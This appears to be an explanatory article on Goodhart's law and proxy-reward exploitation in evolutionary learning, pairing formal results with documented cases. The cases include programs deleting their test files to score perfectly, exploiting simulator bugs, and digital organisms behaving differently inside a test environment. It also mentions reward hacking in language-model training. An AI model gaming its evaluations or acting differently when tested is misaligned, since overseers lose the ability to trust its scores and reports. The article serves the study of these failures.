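# Proxy objectives in evolutionary learning: how approximate rewards are exploited, and what has been done about it

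## Evolutionary learning, and the gap between a goal and a score

Evolutionary learning is a family of computer methods, modeled on biological evolution, that produce programs, designs or sets of rules by repeated copying, random change and selection. The user writes a way of scoring solutions, and the computer keeps and varies the ones that score well. The score usually stands in for something harder to measure, so a candidate can earn a high score and still fail to do what the designer wanted. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, writes that nearly everyone who works with these methods has encountered this problem.

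### The evolutionary loop

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from the field, lists the ingredients of evolution as replication, variation and selection. Each is simple to implement in a computer. Replication is copying a data structure in memory, and variation is randomly perturbing its elements. Selection is any procedure by which some candidates leave more copies than others.

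One of their illustrations is a legged robot that should learn a stable gait, scored on how far it walks before it falls. To make it concrete, suppose the robot has two legs and lives in a simulator, and its controller is a list of twenty numbers that set how far each joint swings and when. The loop then runs like this:

1. Fill a population with controllers whose numbers are random.
2. Run each controller in the simulator and record the distance the robot covers before it falls (evaluation).
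3. Pick parents, favouring the controllers that covered more ground (selection).
4. Copy the parents with small random changes to some of the numbers, and perhaps splice the lists of two parents together (variation).
5. Put the offspring in place of the old population and go back to step 2.

Nearly all the controllers in the first round will topple immediately. A few will get slightly further before toppling, and their offspring will make up more of the next round.

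Suppose four controllers cover 10, 20, 30 and 40 centimetres, and the next generation has ten places. One common procedure fills each place at random, and each candidate's chance of being chosen is its score divided by the sum of all the scores. The 40-centimetre controller then has a 40% chance at each place and leaves four offspring on average, while the other three average one, two and three. Another procedure would give all ten places to the 40-centimetre controller. This second procedure has higher selection pressure, which is how strongly differences in fitness affect the number of copies a candidate leaves.

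Suppose also that the 30-centimetre controller takes two unsteady steps, while the 40-centimetre controller throws the robot forward in a single long dive without taking a step. Under both procedures, the diving controller leaves more offspring.

Some researchers run digital evolution without any such score. Lehman and colleagues describe systems in which programs compete for processor time or storage space, and those that replicate persist, as in nature. Biologists and artificial-life researchers use these systems to study evolution itself. The mismatch between a goal and a score arises in the other mode, which resembles horse breeding in that someone wants a particular result, and has defined a score to measure it.

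### Goal, reward, fitness, proxy

The goal is what the designer wants the evolved system to do, whether or not a score measures any of it. For the robot, the goal is steady walking. The reward is the number that the environment returns for an action or an outcome. The designer chooses the reward, which here might be one point per centimetre. Fitness is the number the algorithm uses to choose which candidates to copy. The evaluator is the program, simulator or test set that computes fitness.

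Reward and fitness are the same in the robot example because the designer uses the points as the fitness, but they can differ. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives, traditionally has a reward for every time step. Evolutionary methods, as Lehman points out, use a fitness that covers an individual's whole evaluation, so the rewards have to be combined into one number. An algorithm that breeds the parts of a system separately also needs a fitness value for each part.

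A proxy is a measure that someone optimises in place of a goal because it usually correlates with the goal. Distance before falling is a sensible proxy for walking, since robots that walk well usually travel farther than robots that walk badly. But a designer who picks it is thinking of robots that walk, and random changes can also produce robots that move in other ways.

### Goodhart's law

The general problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, whose original remark was about monetary policy.

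In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they adopted targets for some measure of the money in the economy, which looked more manageable. Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that each country chose the measure that had so far shown the most stable relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the swings in inflation, house prices and interest rates would have weakened them somewhat anyway, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the authorities had made their targets.

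Goodhart stated this at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, saying that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers, lists his contribution on British experience as the first reference to Goodhart's law. The paper, reprinted as Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*, describes the British authorities' experience with the system they had adopted in 1971 as troublesome and at times unhappy.

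Goodhart describes his law as a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited empirical observation. He contrasts it with the Lucas critique, an argument in economics with more analysis behind it. According to that critique, when the authorities change how they control people, those people change their behaviour because they now have a reason to meet the target. McIntyre (2000) quotes an encyclopaedia's explanation of how this happens in finance, where institutions can easily devise new types of asset. Goodhart adds that the authorities also have an interest in showing that they have met the targets, and may ignore manipulation when they notice it.

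The sentence most people now quote as Goodhart's law came from other writers. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern drew on this in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities, where she wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Lehman, like many others, credits her wording to Goodhart.

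Goodhart's version is about a correlation that someone tries to use for control, while Strathern's covers any measure of performance, so it applies easily to exam results or fitness functions. Neither specifies how much pressure it takes to make a measure unreliable, or how unreliable the measure becomes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates several distinct failures that share the name.

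### Selection needs no intention

An obvious objection to applying the law to evolving programs is that a program consisting of twenty numbers, unlike a banker, doesn't know what the target is and has no reason to get around it.

The objection is right about the numbers, but the loop works without foresight or intention. A random change altered a few entries in a controller. The robot dived in simulation, and the evaluator recorded 40 centimetres. The selection procedure compared 40 with 30 and made more copies of the controller that scored 40. Nothing in this process represented the goal, so nothing could have set out to evade it. Lehman and colleagues say that evolution in general lacks the foresight and intentionality of human creativity.

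Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an online reference article on AI alignment, extends the point to any strong optimiser. Let V be what people value and U the proxy. A neutral search for very high values of U will tend to find places where U overstates V, because overstating V is one way for U to be very high. The article compares the optimiser to a genie who finds the loophole in a wish without any ill will toward the wisher.

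When researchers write that a program "cheated" or "gamed" its fitness function, they are describing how its score relates to the goal, without implying that it had motives. Explaining the intent of the task to a population has no effect, but a designer can try to fix the problem by changing the score, the evaluator, the selection procedure, or how new candidates are generated.

### Three gaps

Several steps can separate what a designer wants from the number that governs copying, and an error can enter at each of them.

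One gap is between the goal and the reward. Lehman gives the example of a bank that wants to lend sensibly and lawfully, and rewards an evolved classifier for accuracy on labelled cases. The example shows that accuracy is a proxy. Improving it will probably help, but it counts all mistakes equally even though some do more harm than others, and a model can reach high accuracy by relying on traits that the law forbids lenders to use.

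Another gap, between the reward and the fitness credited to a part of the system, appears when the algorithm breeds parts that earn their reward together. The main example is learning classifier systems, which are made of if-then rules that receive credit from the reward and are then bred by a genetic algorithm (an evolutionary loop of the kind above). The reward depends on what the whole system does, so some procedure has to divide the credit among the rules. A rule that happens to be active when a large reward arrives may get more credit than a rule that did the necessary work several steps before. This would still happen even if the reward expressed the goal perfectly.

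The remaining gap is between true fitness and measured fitness. True fitness is the score a candidate would get if it could be tested without error under all the conditions that matter. Measured fitness is based on the few trials actually run. A gait that evolved on one simulated floor may depend on the exact friction of that floor. Lehman observes that experiments in evolutionary robotics do not always check how a behaviour generalises, so the training set is also the test set. Some methods deliberately widen the gap to save time, by replacing a slow fitness test with a learned model that approximates it.

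A designer who confuses these gaps will repair the wrong thing. The diving robot would still score about 40 centimetres if it were tested on a thousand simulated floors with perfect physics. Its distance is measured correctly, so the designer needs to change what is rewarded. For a controller that walks well on one floor and falls on every other, distance may be a good thing to reward, and the designer needs to test on more floors. If the individual rules of a classifier system have high fitness while the system as a whole collects little reward, the fault probably lies in how reward is credited to the rules, and a better reward or a longer test may not fix it.

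These gaps are not always clearly separate. Lehman compares a simulator's relation to reality with a proxy's relation to the true objective, and a designer who cares only about real robots could describe a faulty simulator as either kind of gap. One evolved solution can also fall into two gaps, such as a dive that works only on the one floor.

### What counts as exploiting a proxy

Exploiting a proxy means raising it in a way that does not serve the goal. Lehman calls this reward hacking. His example, taken from earlier work on AI safety, is an office-cleaning robot whose fitness goes up with each mess it cleans. The robot can maximise its fitness by making new messes and cleaning them up, which leaves the office no cleaner.

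Lehman treats negative side effects as a separate problem. A robot might reach its destination but knock over a vase on the way. If the designer also wanted the vase intact, the reward left out part of the goal. That omission is exploited only if breaking the vase raised the score, for instance because the path through the vase was shorter and the designer rewarded speed.

Failed search is a different problem from an exploited score. Even when the score expresses the goal exactly, the loop can end with poor candidates because the population has settled on a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves, although much better ones exist further away. For example, a robot might shuffle along for 15 centimetres and fall sooner whenever one of its numbers changes. It hasn't exploited the score, because its low score accurately reflects how badly it walks. More variation or a longer run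 might help, whereas rewriting the fitness function might well make things worse.

The dive is harder to classify because it is both an exploit and a failed search. A finished gait might cover ten metres, far more than any dive, so distance ranks the best possible controller correctly. But it also ranks a dive above two unsteady steps, and the early population contains nothing better than these. If selection pressure is high, the unsteady steppers may die out before any of their descendants can walk. A designer therefore cannot validate a fitness function merely by showing that its maximum is the right behaviour.

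An unexpected solution is not evidence of an exploit. Lehman and colleagues define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from what the experimenter expected, and they stress that it is subjective. They sorted 32 accounts of surprising results into four groups: misspecified fitness functions, software or hardware bugs that evolution uncovered, solutions that went beyond what the experimenter thought possible, and solutions that resembled something in nature. A gait that nobody had imagined meets the goal as well as a familiar one if it carries the robot steadily across the room.

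The reverse error, undervaluing a good candidate, is also possible. A controller that walks slowly and carefully will score poorly if the simulator stops after five seconds, although it does what the designer wanted. The proxy has failed here too, but no candidate has exploited it.

The fitness value alone cannot distinguish an exploit from a real success, since both may have the same value. A person has to compare the behaviour with the goal, and the answer depends on whose goal it is. The dive is an exploit to an engineer who wanted a walking robot, but the same controller is a good and fairly simple solution for one who only needed something to fall across a 35-centimetre gap and press a switch.

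## What selection does to a score that only correlates with the goal

A correlation between a score and a goal is a property of a particular set of candidates, and selection changes that set. How much this hinders progress toward the goal depends on why the scores differ from the candidates' true worth. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms and count evolutionary selection among the pressures that can act on a proxy. Their examples come mostly from wind measurement and schools, but each mechanism has a counterpart in an evolving population.

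### Four mechanisms

In the regressional variant, the score is the goal plus noise. Selecting for high scores also favors lucky candidates, so the winner's score is usually too high. A walking robot given a single trial on a randomly bumpy floor may owe part of its distance to a smooth patch. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as the most fundamental, because every inexact measure produces it.

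The extremal variant occurs when selection moves the population into a region where the earlier correlation between score and goal no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between this variant and regressional error to the difference between extrapolation and interpolation.

Sometimes the measure is too crude. Suppose a designer saves simulator time by predicting how far a robot walks based on the speed s at which it swings its legs. The true distance is 10s − s² metres, but the early controllers all swing the legs at speeds between 0 and 1, where the squared term has little effect, so the designer settles on 10s. Selection then keeps raising the speed. The robots walk farther until s = 5, when they cover 25 metres. At s = 10 the formula gives 100 metres, but the true distance is zero.

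In other cases the conditions change at some boundary. A simulator might handle contact between foot and floor correctly until a foot moves so fast that it passes through the floor between two time steps. The mathematician Terence Tao has described the general problem that a function and a close approximation to it may agree on typical inputs but have their maxima in very different places because of discrepancies at the edges.

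In the causal variant, a measure correlates with the goal but has no influence on it. Robots with good balance can both lift their feet high and walk far, so a designer might reward foot height. Eventually a mutation will raise the knees without improving balance, and the robots that inherit it will lift their feet high but fall over. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example about written answers. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, but selecting for length only makes answers longer. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the causal variant for cases where someone intervenes in a system rather than choosing among its existing states. In an evolutionary loop, the selection step only chooses among candidates, but mutation changes them directly.

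The adversarial variant needs a second party with different goals. Candidates in a simple loop have no goals, but a second evolving population can have the same effect. Suppose a designer breeds spam filters and tests them against a second population of messages, which score a point each time they get through. At first the word "free" is a good sign of spam. Once the filters rely on it, messages without the word leave more offspring, and soon the word no longer helps the filters detect spam.

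### The best of a thousand

The regressional loss is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let V be a candidate's goal value and U its score, with U = V + E. Suppose that V and the error E are independent and that both follow a normal distribution with mean zero. Among candidates with score u, the expected value of V is

u × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E)).

A high score comes partly from the candidate's goal value and partly from luck, in proportion to their variances. If both variances are 1, a candidate with a score of 4 has an expected goal value of 2.

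Suppose a designer keeps the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24. Since the scores have variance 2, the top score averages 3.24 × √2, or 4.58, and the winner's expected goal value is half of that, about 2.3. Selecting on V directly would give about 3.2, so the noise reduces the gain by almost 30%, but the winner is still far better than average. Arbital credits Garrabrant with observing that picking the highest score is still the best strategy in a case like this.

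The winner's score of 4.58 is nevertheless about twice its goal value, an example of what decision analysis calls the optimizer's curse. If someone makes unbiased estimates of many options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option will, on average, be worth less than estimated. Unequal uncertainty makes this worse. In Arbital's example, five actions are worth 10 each, with estimates that have a standard deviation of 2, and five others are worth −20 each, with estimates that have a standard deviation of 100. One of the bad five will have the highest estimate about nine times in ten.

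Noisy fitness tests have the same effect. They favour candidates with highly variable results, such as a controller that usually topples at once but occasionally lurches a long way. If an algorithm stores the best candidate's score and never retests it, a candidate that scored well by luck may survive for many generations because better rivals cannot beat that score.

Averaging several trials per candidate shrinks var(E). With four trials each, the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates has an expected goal value of 2.9 instead of 2.3. But averaging cannot correct a faulty reward, such as the one that favoured the diving robot.

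### Errors with heavy tails

The result is different if errors are usually small but occasionally enormous. Suppose one candidate in 1,000, regardless of merit, triggers a simulator bug that adds a random amount between a hundred and several thousand to its score, and every other candidate is scored correctly. A designer who checks twenty candidates by hand has a 98% chance of finding no errors.

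The table gives the expected goal value of the top-scoring candidate, with V again following a standard normal distribution.

| Candidates tested | Selecting on V itself | Score with normal error | Score with rare bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

A wider search always helps with normal error, but with the bug it helps only up to somewhat more than a hundred candidates, after which it makes the winner worse. With 10,000 candidates, the winner has almost certainly triggered the bug and is on average no better than a candidate picked at random.

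Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more general result. They mainly study language model training, but they also consider a simpler form of optimisation, which keeps only candidates with scores above a threshold and then raises the threshold. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. If the error is independent of V, heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger technical sense, and sufficiently heavier-tailed than V, then the expected V among the survivors returns to the average of the unselected population as the threshold rises. If the error instead has a very light tail, like that of a normal distribution, and V has no upper limit, the expected V grows without bound.

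This happens because a very large sum of a light-tailed and a heavy-tailed quantity is usually due to an extreme value of the heavy-tailed quantity. An extreme score is therefore evidence of an extreme error, and the designer can infer almost nothing about V from it.

A computer with finite memory cannot produce a strictly heavy-tailed distribution, because the numbers it can represent have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues treat a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if its values become large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution fits them well.

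### Errors that depend on the goal

Light tails offer less protection than this suggests. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, programs that score a language model's output in place of human judges, and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails. Yet earlier experiments had found that true quality declined as optimisation against small reward models continued. Kwa and colleagues explain the decline by arguing that the errors were not independent of quality.

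Kwa and colleagues give a small example of how this can happen. Let V be standard normal. Candidates with V between −1 and 1 receive a normal error with variance 4, and all others receive no error. The error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of V. Still, the expected V of the survivors falls from about 0.7 to about 0.3 as the threshold rises from 1 to 3, and it never exceeds 1 at any higher threshold. A score of 6 is much more likely to come from a mediocre candidate with a large error than from a candidate that is truly worth 6. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as zero, but it is 1, because among the candidates that receive errors, those with V close to 1 need the smallest error to pass.

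Other formal work classifies the effects of over-optimising a measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls the law weak when over-optimisation is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) adds a benign case, in which the score and the goal become uncorrelated among the selected candidates but the goal still rises to its maximum. The paper also drops the assumption of independence.

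In their first setting, V and E are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. Among candidates that score above a high threshold m, the expected V is approximately m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). With c = 0, this has the same coefficient as the regressional formula. The numerator a + c is the covariance between the goal and the score, so a score that is positively correlated with the goal never becomes harmful here, however strong the selection is. Their condition that a exceeds b guarantees a positive numerator. Dependence between V and E therefore does no great damage by itself in this setting, but the example from Kwa and colleagues shows that this result relies on joint normality and that light tails are not enough.

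The other setting combines a light-tailed goal with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when the goal value is small. As the threshold m rises, the expected goal value falls towards its minimum in proportion to 1/m^(k−1), where a larger k means a lighter tail. With k = 3, a tenfold higher threshold cuts the expected goal value to a hundredth. A lighter tail makes the decline faster, so the rule of thumb that heavier tails are worse fails when error and goal depend on each other.

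### The Price equation and a takeover

These results describe one act of selection from a fixed distribution. An evolutionary algorithm selects from whatever population it has, builds a new one, and selects again. In 1970 George Price published an equation for the change over a single generation. In the form that *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) uses, the change in the mean of V due to selection is

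Cov(w, V) / w̄,

where w is a candidate's fitness and w̄ is the population mean. The covariance covers only the candidates now in the population. It also involves no causal claim, as *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) points out: the trait may cause the fitness, the fitness may cause the trait, or some third factor may cause both.

In a hypothetical population of 100 under fitness-proportional selection, 99 candidates have a score of 10 and a goal value of 10. One mutant has a score of 13 and a goal value of 8.

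*The Price equation program* (2018) shows how to treat a population of two types by labelling every individual 0 or 1. For the mutant, the covariance between score and goal value is the product of the two types' shares, their difference in score and their difference in goal value: 0.01 × 0.99 × 3 × (−2) = −0.0594. Dividing this by the mean score of 10.03 gives the change in mean goal value after one generation of selection, a drop of about 0.006. That drop is tiny, but the mutant's odds (its share divided by everyone else's) grow by a factor of 13/10 every generation. They start at 1 to 99 and pass 1 to 1 in generation 18.

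| Generation | Mutant's share | Mean score | Mean goal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10.03 | 9.98 |
| 10 | 12% | 10.37 | 9.76 |
| 18 | 53% | 11.60 | 8.94 |
| 30 | 96% | 12.89 | 8.07 |

The score may have looked like an excellent proxy until then. Suppose earlier generations contained candidates with scores from 1 to 9, each with a goal value equal to its score. If the designer plots one candidate at each score from 1 to 10 and adds the mutant, the correlation between score and goal value is still 0.92. But selection has removed the low scorers, and in the current population the correlation is −1.

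The problem won't show in the mean score either. If we replace V in the equation with the score itself, the covariance becomes the variance of the score, which is never negative. Fitness-proportional selection therefore never lowers the expected mean score, whatever happens to the goal. *Hybrid Evolutionary Computation for Continuous Optimization* (2013) uses Price's equation to monitor an algorithm's progress in fitness, and a designer who did the same with a proxy score would see steady improvement.

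The figures in the table are expected values that leave out chance and mutation. In a real population of 100, the mutant has a 27% chance of leaving no copies in the next generation, and its line dies out somewhat more than half the time. Even then, the same mutation can turn up again and may spread.

*Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) sets out the full equation, which accounts for mutation through a further term, the average change in the trait from parent to offspring, weighted by the parent's fitness. If mutation makes the average offspring 0.1 worse than its parent, the extra 0.006 in the first generation will be too small to notice.

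### Unhackable rewards

The mutant took over because the score and the goal ranked two candidates in opposite orders. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a designer can rule this out. A policy, in their analysis, is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation. They call two reward functions hackable if switching from some policy to another raises the expected value of one reward and lowers that of the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the expected proxy reward cannot lower the expected true reward.

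Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom but none for the kitchen, the two rewards are unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a given room or leaves it, with nothing in between. Any increase in the proxy then means at least one more clean room out of the attic and bedroom, which makes up for the point lost if the robot stops cleaning the kitchen. If the proxy gives a point only for the attic, the pair is hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which is worth more to the owner.

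If the robot can choose at random, the proxy that was safe for definite choices becomes hackable. A policy that always cleans just the kitchen scores 0 on the two-room proxy and 1 on the owner's measure. Switching to a policy that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, raises the proxy score to 0.5 but lowers the owner's to 0.5.

Suppose a set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means some policy together with all sufficiently small changes to it. Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions are then unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them is constant. The proof relies on expected reward being linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. Considering only near-optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not avoid this result, because both sets still contain an open set.

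With a finite set of policies, the conclusion reverses. For any true reward, some non-constant proxy ranks the policies differently and is still unhackable, provided at least two of the policies behave differently. Such a proxy can be found by gradually changing the true reward until two policies are about to swap places. At that point they tie, which changes the ranking without reversing the order of any pair.

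A controller made of twenty numbers in a computer's memory belongs to a finite set, so a safe proxy exists for it, though the designer's proxy may not be safe. If the numbers are treated as continuous, they may still reach only a small subset of all possible policies, with no open set in it. Skalse and colleagues give examples of such subsets, some with a safe proxy and some without.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) criticises the definition as too restrictive because it rejects nearly every useful proxy. Skalse and colleagues concede that it is strict and that a hackable proxy may never be hacked, because the pair of policies that makes it hackable might be one that no search would encounter.

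### Stopping early

If the true reward first rises and then falls, a designer could try to stop at the peak. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) work out when this is possible without measuring the true reward. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Described this way, the possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and every reward function has one direction in which it increases fastest. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two rewards differ.

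A search that climbs the proxy from inside the solid first moves straight in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, the true reward rises too. When the search reaches a face, it can only move along it, and this change of direction may make the true reward start to fall.

Suppose the designer knows that the angle is at most θ. Karwowski and colleagues prove that a step cannot reduce the true reward as long as the proxy's gain per unit of distance is at least sin θ times its gain in the direction where the proxy rises fastest. If θ is 30 degrees, the designer should stop when the rate of gain has dropped to half of that maximum. If the rate declines steadily along the path, this stopping point also gives the best guaranteed outcome on the path.

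They tested the rule in small artificial environments, including grid worlds and randomly generated decision problems, with 30,400 data points. The true reward dropped at some stage in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule and in none with it, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. In the other four-fifths of the experiments, there was no drop to prevent, so stopping early could only reduce the reward. If the designer's estimate of θ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and the true reward can fall as much as it would without the rule.

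*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result, called Goldilocks' law. Some proxies that lead to catastrophe when a sufficiently capable agent maximises them can still be useful to an agent with sufficiently limited capabilities. The theorem establishes only that such proxies exist, so a designer cannot tell from it whether a particular proxy is one of them.

### Where evolving populations depart from the theory

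The best-of-1,000 calculation assumes independent draws, but offspring resemble their parents, so the same amount of error in a single generation can have quite different consequences depending on whether it is inherited. If a robot scores well because it was tested on a smooth patch of floor, its offspring inherit its controller but not the lucky conditions. Noise of this kind makes selection less efficient, but it doesn't carry over to the next test. If a robot scores well by diving, its offspring inherit the dive, which the score still overvalues, and selection can build on it for generations.

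The theorems about tails describe what happens as selection from one fixed distribution gets stricter. A population of 1,000 can select no more strictly than one in 1,000 in one generation, so a single generation may stay far from the limit the theorems describe. But mutation then produces candidates that were very rare in the original distribution, and no sample of early candidates will show how large the score's errors on them can be.

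Price's equation tracks the population's change only one step at a time. Predicting later generations also requires knowing how the covariance will change, and *Inhomogeneous maps and mathematical theory of selection* shows that this takes further statistics of the distribution. The takeover example was predictable only because it had two fixed types. *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem* (Altenberg, 1995) argues that standard explanations of why genetic algorithms work had implicitly assumed a correlation between the fitness of parents and offspring. Price's theorem makes that assumption explicit. Where the correlation is weak, selection has little lasting effect on either the score or the goal.

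Early stopping can also end a run too soon. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that the true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation of a proxy intensifies, so a first decline would mean the best is over. But the proof requires a single parameter to control the whole distribution of outputs in a regular way, and mutation and chance don't guarantee this in an evolving population. The goal value may fall and later recover, for example if the descendants of a diving robot discover walking.

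The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues carries over better, because its theorem holds for any two policies, including a parent and its mutant offspring. The rate of gain is unlikely to decline steadily in evolution, where long plateaus often precede sudden jumps, but without a steady decline the rule still prevents a drop in true reward and only stops at a worse point. The requirements that are harder to meet are a sound estimate of the angle and a fitness that sums rewards for single actions, which a tournament rank, for example, does not.

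Weaker selection pressure delays a takeover without removing the need to stop. If the mutant in the takeover example had a 3% advantage in offspring instead of 30%, chance would eliminate its line more often, but a surviving line would still be expected to hold the majority by about generation 156.

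## Evolved solutions that scored well and missed the goal

The diving robot is a made-up example, but researchers have found many real programs like it. Most of the documented cases come from the collection by Lehman and colleagues, who group them by how they surprised the experimenter. Sorting them by what the evolved solution exploited is more useful to a designer, because a faulty measure, a faulty simulator and an exposed evaluation procedure need different repairs.

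### Exploiting the measure

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures whose bodies were made of connected blocks and whose small neural networks set the torque at each joint. He wanted them to travel over land, and he scored each one on its average ground velocity over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for clever limbs or snake-like motion, but the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and to fall over, and some somersaulted to keep moving a little longer.

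Selection favoured height because a taller tower falls farther. If a tower topples and its centre lands half the tower's height away, then over ten seconds a 2-metre tower averages roughly 0.1 metres per second and a 20-metre tower averages roughly 1. Every increase in height raises the score, whereas legs add little until several joints move in coordination. Sims removed the advantage by letting each creature settle before its motion counted.

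Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, using a different simulator. He first scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This often worked, producing creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground. But some runs produced tall, static towers, whose centre of gravity was high without any movement. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest distance between the ground and the block that had started out lowest, so a motionless tower would score zero. The new runs produced a long thin pole with a few large blocks on top. The creature kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot into the air as it turned over. Some scores were nearly ten times better than before, and Krcah discovered why only by watching the creatures move.

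GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving changed versions of their code, and its fitness function is the number of tests a version passes. MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no two numbers in the wrong order. A test that also compared the output numbers with the input numbers would have rejected it. In another project, the fitness function limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that never reached the limit because they slept forever instead of computing anything.

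Sometimes the measure omits a requirement so obvious to experts that nobody wrote it down. An evolutionary search for a lens system beat two earlier designs by a factor of two and met the formal specifications, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Marc Schoenauer tried to infer the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions, scoring candidate layouts by a standard geological criterion for how well the waves align. The experimenters were delighted with the very high scores until an expert looked at the layouts and found chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks that no one with experience of seismic data would accept.

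In all these cases the evaluator computed the score correctly, and the gap lay between the goal and the reward.

### Exploiting the simulator

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved control software for the equipment that brakes aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums. The goal was a fast but safe stop, and the score rewarded low mechanical stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected to wait many generations, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he began to suspect the simulator.

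The controllers produced enormous forces. A number too large for the memory set aside for it can roll over to zero, as a car's odometer does after its last digit, so the simulator sometimes recorded a force of zero. This meant no stress and a perfect score. The population probably did not evolve this behavior gradually, because a controller that brakes somewhat too hard scores badly. An early candidate probably braked extremely hard by chance.

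Some of Sims's creatures also exploited errors in his simulator. It updated their motion with the Euler method, which treats velocity as constant during each short time step. The resulting errors are small for ordinary movement but can build up when movement is fast. Some swimming creatures twitched small body parts so quickly that the errors propelled them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Some jumping creatures knocked the corners of two body parts together, which triggered a fault in the collision code and threw them into the air.

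When Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots, their simulator saved computing time by taking longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, which it estimated to be more stable. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. Within one long step, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected contact. The physics engine then pushed them out, which made the robot vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. Because a robot's design determined how accurately the simulator tested it, selection favoured the designs it tested least accurately. The team raised the minimum robot size, increased the damping at ground contact and changed how the simulator calculated the time step.

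Evolutionary search can also exploit a well-tested model. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and they used the physicists' own carefully vetted model of the forces between atoms as the fitness function. The search placed all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists patched the model, but the next search returned low-energy results that broke another physical law, and the physicists then ended the collaboration. This is an example of the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, because the search went beyond the arrangements that physicists normally look at.

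In the video game NERO, players train evolving robots and can put up walls for them to walk around. During development, the robots evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the game engine and let them walk straight up the walls.

A team at the University of Freiburg evolved players for the Atari game Q\*bert, using the game's points as fitness. One player repeatedly lured an enemy into jumping off the platform with it. This earned points, and because of a bug, the player didn't lose a life. Another finished the first level in a particular sequence, after which the game stayed on that level and kept awarding points. This player scored nearly a million, while the previous best was around 24,000. It succeeded if the goal was a high score, but its score is weak evidence of how well the method learns to play the game as its designers intended.

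### Interfering with the evaluation, or responding to it

In another GenProg experiment, the fitness function compared a program's output with the ideal output, stored in text files. After several generations, many programs received perfect scores at once, but the researchers read them and found that they were still broken. One candidate had deleted all the target files when it ran, and the test function gave a perfect score whenever the files were missing, so other candidates received perfect scores too. When all scores are equal, their variance is zero, so by Price's equation selection can no longer improve the programs.

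Opponents can also be part of an evaluation. In 1997, Risto Miikkulainen's students at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament for programs that played five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by immediately playing on a square extremely far away. The other programs expanded their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

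Charles Ofria's digital organisms evaded a test by behaving differently in it, without altering the test itself. Ofria was studying how self-copying programs withstand harmful mutations, and he wanted to stop them from evolving faster replication. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and eliminated the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant at first, as he intended, but then began to rise.

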